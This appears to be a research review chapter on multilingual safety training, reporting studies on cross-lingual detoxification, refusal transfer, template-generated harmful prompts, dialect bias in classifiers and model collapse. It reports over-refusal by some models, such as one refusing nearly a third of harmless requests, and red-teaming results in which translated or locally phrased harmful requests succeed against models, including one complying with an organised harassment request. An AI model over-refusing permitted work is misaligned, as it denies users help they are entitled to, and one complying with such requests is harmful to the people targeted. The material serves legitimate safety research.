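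Turning these 36 neurons down by hand lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO training in English also reduced their activity in every language. This is good evidence that shared neurons explain much of the transfer, although DPO changed all of mGPT's parameters and may have worked in other ways.

Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages. Xiaochen Li and colleagues could partly predict transfer from how often mGPT's representation of a sentence was closest to that of its English translation. That rate correlated with the drop in toxicity (r = 0.73) and accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The study could include only languages that Perspective API scores, so it leaves out the low-resource languages where transfer is probably worst.

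### Why did supervised fine-tuning transfer less reliably?

*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports much less consistent results. The researchers fine-tuned each of four models on 300 harmless sentences in one language, then had it complete toxic sentences in several languages. The table gives the results for Aya Expanse 8B, whose average toxicity before fine-tuning was 23 on a scale of 0 to 100. A negative number means toxicity rose.

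| Training language | Reduction in the same language, in points | Average reduction over the test languages, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| German | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Arabic | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| English | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Chinese | not given | −8.2 |
| Hindi | −12.7 | −9.6 |

The paper's text gives a reduction of 2.34 for English, but its table gives that figure for Arabic. Someone who reads only the text would think that English training had helped.

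These results fit poorly with Beniwal and colleagues' conclusion that transfer is better among Indo-European languages and depends on a shared script and on each language's share of the pretraining text. Hindi is Indo-European but did worst. English shares a script with Spanish and German, yet training on English raised toxicity, while training on Arabic lowered it slightly.

Training on Hindi also made the model more toxic in Hindi, so the training failed even without having to transfer to another language. The model improved more in German after training on Spanish (16.8 points) than after training on German. With only 300 sentences per language, differences between the sentences could affect the results as much as differences between the languages.

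The training method probably explains much of the contrast with Xiaochen Li and colleagues' results. They used about 80 times as many examples and trained with DPO, which, unlike SFT, also trains a model on examples of what to avoid.

### Does refusal training transfer?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise what the user wants, and the request may contain no rude words. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models refuse some requests in English but comply with them in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues built the RefusEU dataset to test how far refusal training carries over among 12 European languages.

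Language models wrote the harmful requests, covering 14 categories of harm in ten styles. Two safety classifiers had to agree that a request was harmful. For each request, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a refusal, and a version of the model that no longer refuses wrote a harmful answer. This gave more than 4,000 DPO pairs per language. All 1,200 refusals checked by hand were valid.

The researchers trained two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had already removed the tendency to refuse. Those developers did this by finding the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and removing it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,400 test requests per language. The less-resourced languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

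| Training data | Training pairs | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, six less-resourced | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, six less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

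English training alone removed more than 90% of the harmful answers from both models. This transfer may partly reflect the safety training both models had already received. A model that had never learned to refuse in Slovenian might gain less from English data.

The 70B model trained only on English still complied with 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, but almost none of the English ones. This supports the paper's conclusion that English-only training is not enough, but the 8B model's ASR does not. The paper's text says the mixture of all 12 languages worked best for both models, but its table shows a lower ASR for the 8B model after English-only training.

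After English-only training, the smaller model answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its answers in the less-resourced languages also became less fluent and less correct. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language.

The smaller model's ASR may have been so low partly because it switched to English, where its English safety training would apply directly. Consistent with this, the researchers found that making small models keep to the user's language can reduce their safety. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the safest of the other models they tested, answered nearly every harmful request with the same English sentence.

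They also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. Averaged over the 12 test languages, ASR was 2.5% after training on English, 3.5% after French, 15% after Lithuanian and 21% after Latvian. Even in Latvian, ASR was lower after training on English (6.2%) than after training on Latvian (8.1%).

Krasnodębska and colleagues report that safety training transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. But the attack success rate in Lithuanian was 18% after training on Latvian, a close relative, and only 6% after training on French. The model's existing proficiency in the training language seems to matter more than how closely the languages are related.

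### Early multilingual safety data

*Aya Model* (2024) describes an early way to make safety data for many languages. Aya's developers, who built the model for 101 languages, translated published harmful prompts and gave them to a teacher model with a safety preamble, a standing instruction about when to refuse. The teacher wrote a new refusal to each prompt in the target language, so nobody had to write refusal templates. The developers then trained Aya on the prompts and refusals without the preamble, so that it would learn to refuse without being told. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduced harmful answers by 78% to 89%, as judged by human experts.

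Translated prompts mostly cover harms that matter to English speakers. For the Alignment Prism, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers to write about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages and label each harm as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as encouraging suicide. Recognising a local harm requires knowledge of a culture or its history, as with prejudice against the Badjao, an indigenous people in the Philippines. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local.

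The researchers had too few prompts for training, so they had Command R+ write variations of 50 global and 50 local prompts per language. Command R+ and a 35-billion-parameter Aya model answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The resulting 5,457 pairs made up about 15% of the training data, and the rest was for general skills.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six languages reduced harmful answers by 56.6% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and by 54.7% with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). On ordinary questions, judges preferred the DPO model's answers to those of the original model 71% of the time. On human-written prompts, the reduction was 79% in Arabic but only 32% in French, where answers to local prompts became more harmful.

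Training only on local harms worked best. With DPO, it reduced local harms by 71% and global ones by 78%, compared with 60% and 64% when the training data included both kinds. The researchers don't know why. If the result holds up, a developer with a small budget could gain more from local examples than from additional translations of familiar English ones.

GPT-4 judged these results and missed many harmful answers. In a sample that people also rated, GPT-4 found 31% of the original model's answers harmful, while the human raters found 57%. After SFT, the figures were 11% and 26%. The relative reduction is similar (64% and 55%), but anyone who relied on GPT-4's figures would underestimate the trained model's rate of harmful answers by more than half.

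The most recent comparison of multilingual with English data comes from Multi-SFT, the collection in five European languages described earlier. Baiamonte and colleagues found that all nine of their models scored higher on a multilingual safety test after training on Multi-SFT than after training on the English originals, by an average of about 15 points out of 100. The gain could also come from changes to the answers to harmful prompts. The researchers replaced these answers with new refusals in Multi-SFT, while the English version may have kept the unsafe answers found in one of the original datasets.

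### Using the model's own English safety training

Most of these methods require someone to produce good answers in every target language. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoid this by using one model as both teacher and student. Suppose the target language is Bengali:

1. The student gets a harmful request in Bengali.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, gets the Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
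3. One of the two writes an answer.
4. At each token of that answer, the program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and trains the student to match the teacher.

The teacher tends to give safer answers because it can use its English safety training. With $x$ as the Bengali request, $x^{\text{en}}$ as the English one, $c$ as the instruction and $y_{<t}$ as the answer so far, training reduces

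$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,x^{\text{en}},c,y_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over the tokens. The method gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Suppose the teacher's confidence is 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. If the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is only 0.045. The first word of a refusal will often be a token of the first kind.

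The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3-8B on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, when the student model wrote the training answers. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so the other six languages appeared only in the test.

| Language | In the training data? | Before | SFT on refusals | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 11.1% | 1.3% |
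| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the average attack success rate in the six languages absent from training from 29% to 2.5%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced it to 11.5%. Self-distillation also preserved general ability. The model's score on multilingual mathematics problems rose from 56% to 58%, while SFT on refusals reduced it to 21%.

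Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and instruction worked badly. The attack success rate was 11.6%, and the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48% to 19%. The researchers suspect that the student learned a shortcut from the refusals without learning to recognise harm.

The method can't teach a model a language it doesn't know. With the better of two versions, the attack success rate against Qwen-3-8B in Swahili fell only from 95% to 64%. But Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks, and these made up 57 of the 64 points. Only 7% of the answers were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but then failed to write usable Swahili.

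Qin and colleagues also name two requirements: a model that is already safe in English or another major language, and good translations of the harmful requests. Their main tests don't measure over-refusal, so the gains may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

### Building safety data from templates

Good translations of harmful requests are hard to get because well-trained models often refuse to translate them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) solve this in *How I Aligned Your Model* by removing the harmful words before translating. They used Google's Gemma 4 31B for most of the steps. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, came out in October.

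1. **Make a template.** The generator finds the few words that make a request harmful and replaces each with a slot labelled by type, such as a target group or an illegal substance.
2. **Translate it.** The generator translates the text around the slots and writes two paraphrases. Without the harmful words, it has less reason to refuse.
3. **Fill the slots with harmful terms.** Each of the three versions gets up to five sets of terms, which makes up to 15 harmful requests per original and language.
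4. **Fill them with harmless terms.** This produces an ordinary request that is worded like a harmful one.
5. **Add local references.** For each language, the generator writes a "cultural card" that lists groups, organisations, events and disputes that matter to its speakers. It then rewrites some requests around entries from the card.

A second model, gpt-oss-120B, checks the results at each stage. In early versions, it sometimes explained why a request was harmful and then judged it harmless. It now answers a separate yes-or-no question on each criterion, and a program combines the answers. The researchers dropped an automatic grammar check because most of the errors it flagged in German text were not errors.

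The harmless versions are either "direct" requests, which a model can answer in full, or "bounded" ones, where a good answer leaves out some dangerous detail. Only direct requests count toward over-refusal, because refusing a bounded one isn't clearly a mistake.

This process turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages for training and testing. It also turned another 200 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, into a test set of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. All versions of a prompt stay together in either the training data or the test data. The local references were the hardest part, and only about 28% of the templates had a slot that an entry from the card could sensibly fill.

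### Attack success before and after translation

The table gives results on the HarmBench prompts. The English column uses the original prompts, and the next two are averages over languages.

| Model | ASR, English originals | ASR, translated | ASR, with local references | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
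| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

Olmo refused or safely handled all 200 English prompts but complied with 13.7% of the translated ones, which an English-only test would have missed. Llama showed the opposite pattern, so a developer can't correct an English score by adding a fixed allowance for other languages. Qwen3.5 was safe in both English and translation, with few needless refusals, while GPT-OSS-20B was safe but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests.

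The translated prompts also have new terms in their slots, so the English and translated columns differ in more than language. Some of the new terms may be milder or more harmful than the originals, which could account for part of the drop for Llama and part of the rise for Olmo.

Local references lowered the attack success rate for most models, perhaps because naming real extremist groups and using real slurs makes the harm more obvious. They still exposed failures that translation missed. When requests differed only in whether they used local or generic terms, both versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that worked in at least one version worked in both.

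In one German example, Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions of a request to organise harassment, including one about a football referee. It complied when the request named a real extremist movement and used the movement's term for naturalised citizens. After training on MSafeTemp, it refused that version too.

### What training on the templates changed

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless versions, and general instructions. They then applied DPO to pairs of the fine-tuned model's own answers. The table shows the results for models that already had ordinary post-training. Each cell gives the figure before training, after SFT, and after SFT and DPO.

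| Model | ASR on HarmBench, % | Over-refusal on HarmBench, % | School mathematics (GSM8K), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

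Where the attack success rate (ASR) was high before training, SFT produced most of the reduction. It also made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests. DPO reversed this increase for Apertus-8B and nearly reversed it for Llama, while keeping ASR low. Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as it had before training.

The loss in mathematics ranged from 7 to 16 points, and DPO recovered almost none of it. Final losses on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, ranged from zero to about 8 points. The researchers suspect that the general instructions in the mixture weren't good enough, so other developers might be able to avoid part of this loss.

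The attack success rate also fell in languages absent from the training data, by nearly as much as in the 44 training languages. This suggests the models learned something more general than a list of refusals. But the test prompts for the new languages came from the same template process, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new languages than of transfer to new kinds of request.

All four models had little room to improve on the human-written prompts from the Alignment Prism, where their ASR was 2.1% or lower before the extra training and 0.5% or lower after DPO. The large gains are therefore mostly on synthetic prompts. The judge that scored the responses comes from the same model family as the one that checked the training answers, so the scores may be biased toward the trained models. On a sample of 5,000 responses, however, two judges from another family agreed on the direction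 of the main results.

### How reliable are the labels?

Safety experts who were fluent or native speakers made 600 judgements on a sample of MSafeTemp in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful.

If the other 35% of the "harmless" requests really deserve a refusal, Olmo's over-refusal rate of 28% after SFT could, in principle, consist entirely of correct refusals. The rise from 2.7% still shows that the model became much stricter, but the absolute rates probably overstate over-refusal.

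The same labels also shaped the training data, so some models may have learned to answer requests that native speakers would want them to refuse. The check had only one or two raters per language, too few to show where the problem is worst. But human checks are possible in less-resourced languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained classifiers on safety data that annotators had labelled in ten African languages.

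### Why do the studies disagree?

Across these studies, safety training in one language usually helps in others, but it helps least where the model knows the language poorly. English training reduced mGPT's toxicity in Hindi and Korean, but by less than in most other languages. After English-only training, the 70B Llama model's attack success rate in Slovenian fell from 73% to 20%, still its highest in any language. Qwen's answers in Swahili became safer but were mostly unusable. The safety data probably explains these gaps only partly, because the model also has to connect a Slovenian request with what it learned from English ones and then write a usable answer.

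Larger models are not always safer across languages. In the RefusEU experiments, the larger model kept to the user's language and made better use of multilingual data, but it was less safe than the smaller one after English-only training. Among the Apertus models, translated prompts had a higher attack success rate against the 70B version (13.0%) than against the 8B version (10.1%). The rate for the newer Apertus-v1.5-8B was only 1.9% on the same prompts, so the training recipe can matter more than the number of parameters.

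The type of harm probably explains the largest differences in how well safety training transfers across languages. Toxic wording depends partly on neurons that promote abusive words in many languages, and training can make these neurons less active whatever the user asks. Refusal depends on understanding the request, which models do less well in some languages. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, since none of the studies trained the same model on both tasks and compared how well each transferred.

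Side results suggest that refusing harmful requests and avoiding toxic output are at least partly separate skills. Training on MSafeTemp cut the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 15.9% to 2.0%, but the model's score on PolygloToxicityPrompts, where lower is better, rose from 4.4 to 6.1. In the RefusEU experiments, refusal training reduced toxic output from roughly 20% to below 5%, but those models had just lost their ability to refuse, so they had much more room to improve.

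## What does targeted data cost in variety and helpfulness?

When developers keep only the answers that a classifier scores best, much of the text they discard is toxic, but some is harmless. The harmless text can include unusual phrasings, conversations about minority groups, or a dialect that the classifier handles badly. Tests of mathematics and reasoning rarely reveal this loss because they contain hardly any such text.

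### How selection removes a dialect

The effect can be large even when the classifier's error is moderate. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that the open classifier toxic-bert scores African American English (AAE) 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. This average doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of the texts' content, but it is a realistic figure to use in an example.

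Suppose a teacher model writes two answers to each of four prompts, one in each dialect, and the classifier multiplies the score of every AAE answer by 1.8. The ratings below are invented.

| Prompt | Standard English answer | AAE answer, rated by readers | AAE answer, scored by the classifier | Kept by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | Standard |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | AAE |
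| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Standard |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.27 | Standard |

Readers find the two sets of answers equally toxic on average and would keep two answers in each dialect. The classifier keeps only one AAE answer, and for prompt C it keeps the more toxic answer. If the true scores in both dialects are spread evenly between zero and the same maximum, the classifier keeps the AAE answer in 1/(2 × 1.8), or 28%, of such comparisons instead of half.

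Generating more candidates can make this worse. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the classifier adds a fixed penalty of one standard deviation to AAE text. The selected answer is then in AAE 24% of the time with one candidate in each dialect, but 14% of the time with five in each. Selecting from $k$ candidates can make a kind of answer at most $k$ times as common, as explained earlier, but there is no similar limit on how rare it can become.

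### Early evidence from detoxified models

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found this kind of damage when they applied four detoxification methods to an older model, GPT-2. One of the methods, filtering, resembles targeted sampling. GPT-2 generates ten continuations and a program returns the least toxic, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The other three methods fine-tune GPT-2 on non-toxic comments or steer its choice of words.

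A steering method called PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. With another steering method, GeDi, it was about 400 times as high at the strongest setting tested.

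Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Detoxification lowered quality more after AAE prompts, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods use. Annotators who don't know AAE often misjudge it as toxic, and abusive comments often target minority groups, so both the dialect and the groups' names become associated with the toxic label.

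Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar damage from filtering pretraining text. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at DeepMind after removing every document with a Perspective API score above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. EMT on toxic prompts fell from 0.72 to 0.47. The model became worse at predicting text in general, and worsened most on text about marginalised groups and text in AAE. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group tested, but filtering worsened predictions of these sentences the most.

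Human raters also checked outputs that still scored above 0.75 for toxicity after detoxification. With the strongest methods, most of these weren't toxic. In the strictly filtered model, 30% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower the score could therefore have removed mostly harmless text.

Prediction tests can miss such damage, for a reason that Welbl and colleagues proved. Suppose a filter accepts a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $a(x)$, which is never below $\epsilon$. The filtered model's probability for the text is $p(x)a(x)/Z$, where $Z$, the overall acceptance rate, is at most 1. That is at least $\epsilon\,p(x)$, so

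$$\text{increase in loss per token}\;\le\;\frac{-\ln\epsilon}{n}$$

If the filter rejected 99 of every 100 texts that mention women, the loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by at most 0.046. The model's ordinary loss was about 2.4, so a topic could almost disappear from the output while the loss rose by only 2%. A developer should therefore also count how often topics and dialects appear in the output.

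### Do newer classifiers and models do better?

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tests five open systems in 11 languages on veiled hate without slurs or swearing, and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The table shows three of the systems. Each cell gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of veiled hate missed.

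| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 56% / 29% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

Targeted sampling depends on how well a classifier ranks sentences. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier, the kind of tool a developer would use for selection, reached only 0.52 in English and at most 0.64 in any language. Given a veiled insult and a harmless reply that mentions the same group, a classifier as weak as the English one could keep the insult almost half the time. However, the test compared sentences on different subjects, so the error rate for two answers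 to the same prompt may differ.

The larger guard models ranked sentences much better in nine of the languages, averaging 0.81. They stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in Arabic and romanised Hindi, where native speakers reached 0.86 and 0.92. Two of the three researchers work for a moderation company. The researchers tested the guard models outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots, and a model designed for that task could still be a poor choice for selecting training text.

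Reward models are also less reliable on AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on comparisons in mainstream English and on machine translations of them into AAE. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on the AAE versions, on average. When a request for a partner's phone PIN was in mainstream English, one model scored the refusal higher, but when the request was in AAE, it scored the answer that disclosed the PIN higher.

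The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is weaker. All 17 scored the mainstream version higher in the machine-translated pairs, but only six did in pairs where people had written both versions. The translations were only moderately natural, so some models may have been penalising awkward text. The scores for the human-written pairs are also hard to interpret because those pairs had no prompts.

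Pretraining data loses variety before any model generates text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 large collections for AAE and found it in as few as 0.007% of documents. They also found that a filter for pages with banned words removed about 8% of all documents from C4, a web collection, but 37% of those identified as AAE. However, the tool that identified the dialect was unreliable. Native speakers who checked a sample found AAE features in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the rest were search terms and rappers' names. This unreliability would also make it hard for a developer to correct a classifier's scores separately for each dialect. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE.

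*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) reports that larger chat models still favor standard English. The six open models it covers, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, preferred standard English continuations even after text in African American English (AAE). AAE's use of multiple negatives, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference most strongly. Detoxification may not be the cause, since a shortage of AAE in pretraining could have the same effect. Steering the models' activations toward AAE helped about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included fine-tuning.

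Dialect can also weaken protection. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, found that one filter over-flagged harmless AAE prompts while another missed harmful prompts in the same dialect. Making such filters stricter or more lenient would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

### What happens when training on generated text is repeated?

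A single round of selection leaves much of a dataset's variety in place, but repeated rounds can remove far more, and variety can shrink even without selection. Suppose a phrasing appears in one of every 52,000 texts that a model generates, and the next model trains on 52,000 of those texts. The phrasing has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If the next model then never produces it, later models can't learn it from generated text. Errors in learning also accumulate from one model to the next, so rare content disappears first and the output eventually becomes repetitive or wrong. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in work released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024.

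Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the result depends on throwing away the old data. In their experiments, models degraded when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but not when developers kept the real data and added each new batch to it. They also proved this for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error grows without limit. With accumulation, the total after $n$ generations is proportional to

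$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\;<\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

so it never exceeds 1.64 times the error after the first generation.

Both results concern text that nobody has selected. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when someone picks a favorite from $K$ candidates before each round of training. The chance of picking a candidate $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is its reward. With many candidates and a model that learns the selected data perfectly, each round changes the probability of $x$ to

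$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmless replies equally often, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. Each round multiplies the odds in favor of the first kind by $e^{0.2}$. The second kind makes up 12% of replies after 10 rounds and less than 2% after 20. Targeted sampling would narrow the data faster than this noisy choice because it always keeps the highest-scoring reply.

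For any number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\left[e^{r}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs score better than others. In the limit, every output has the maximum reward and the variance is zero. This doesn't necessarily mean that all the outputs are identical, because different texts can share the top score. A score with only a few levels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", would in theory preserve more variety than one that ranks every harmless reply.

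Their experiments used small images of ten kinds of object. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them, selected according to a reward. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the output became almost all airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was a classifier's confidence, whatever the object. The proportions of objects still grew more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some objects than others. A toxicity classifier could narrow the range of dialects in the same way, even though its score isn't meant to measure dialect.

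Mixing in real data limits this drift without fully preventing it. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of selected synthetic data to real data, the model's distance from the real data stays within

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{real}})\le-\ln\left(1-\lambda(K-1)\right)$$

provided that $\lambda<1/(K-1)$. This condition means that the synthetic share of the data must be below $1/K$, or under 10% when selecting from ten candidates. That is probably stricter than necessary. In the confidence experiment, the proportions stayed roughly even with one-third synthetic data, more than the theorem allows for pools of three or more.

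Later work examines less favorable conditions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data wasn't enough when someone deliberately corrupted the selection of images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to users whose preferences change as they see more of the model's output, so preferences and output can drift together. It also gives a method for choosing which real data to mix in and how much. The tests used images and GPT-2 trained on news text, so there is still no evidence from current language models. A developer who selects data once and trains a student once has little reason to worry about this loop. The risk is greater for developers who repeat the cycle or train on web text that other people have already selected from model output.

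### How varied is synthetic safety data?

Havrilla and colleagues concluded from their survey that data quality mainly helps a model on cases like those in its training data, while diversity helps on unfamiliar ones. Safety tools need both, because they have to handle familiar kinds of abuse as well as the new ones people keep finding.

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether language models can write the toxic half of a training set for detoxification, the task of rewriting a rude sentence as a polite one with the same meaning. They removed the safety restrictions from several models, had them make ordinary sentences toxic, and trained a small rewriting model on the resulting pairs. The ordinary sentences came from either the polite half of an existing detoxification dataset or negative film reviews. The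 table shows some of the results. The joint score combines politeness, fluency and similarity of meaning.

| Who wrote the toxic sentences | Source sentences | Different insults in the data | Similarity of meaning | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Detoxification dataset | 390 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Cogito 8B | Detoxification dataset | 310 | 0.619 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3 72B | Detoxification dataset | 293 | 0.634 | 0.451 |
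| Qwen3 8B | Detoxification dataset | 320 | 0.645 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3 32B | Film reviews | 386 | 0.490 | 0.338 |
| Llama 3 8B | Film reviews | 353 | 0.481 | 0.322 |

Human data gave the best result, and the model-generated data was more repetitive. In one dataset, Qwen3 32B used one swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. Pletenev and colleagues call this lack of variety the root cause of the lower scores.

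Their figures don't support that explanation very well. The film-review data contained nearly as many different insults as the human data but gave by far the worst results, mainly because the rewritten sentences lost their original meaning. Among the sets made from the detoxification dataset, the one with the fewest insults did better than some with more. The number of different insults therefore doesn't predict how useful the data will be, though repetition may still be part of the problem. They also cite earlier work in which people wrote the toxic sentences and models wrote the polite ones, with results about as good as those from fully human data. This is encouraging for targeted sampling, which needs models to write the harmless side.

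Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (May 2026) tested diversity more directly in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered the activations of OLMo-2 models to produce text with one of four faults (toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination, or claims that a source document doesn't support). They then trained a detector on that text plus real examples without the fault, and tested it on real data.

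Stronger steering usually made the fault more obvious and the text less coherent. In seven of eight combinations of model and fault, it also made the dataset more repetitive, as measured by how well a compression program could shrink it. MTLD, which measures vocabulary variety in each text separately, fell much less and would not have shown most of this change.

Steered data led to a better detector than data from ordinary prompting in only 41 of 136 runs. Most of those 41 runs involved unsupported claims, and none involved toxicity. Toxicity was also the hardest fault to produce by steering, so variety may have little to do with the failure on toxicity.

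The researchers recommend using the harmonic mean of three scores to choose the steering strength: how clearly the text shows the fault, how coherent it is, and how varied it is. The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

The evidence for this rule is mixed. Adding variety made the average predict performance more consistently across the four faults. But in the main experiment, coherence alone predicted the detector's performance for unsupported claims better ($r = 0.60$) than any version of the three-part average (at most 0.27). In a smaller experiment that steered a single layer of the model, the three-part average had a correlation above 0.6. The rule is a quick first check, but a developer still has to train and test the detector.

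### Why do refusal examples cause over-refusal?

Training on refusals can also make a model less helpful. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 20 training requests, and the model should refuse all of them. The model can fit those examples perfectly by refusing whenever the word appears, without learning to recognise harm. It may then refuse to help a user kill a frozen computer program, because nothing in the data teaches it that such a request is harmless.

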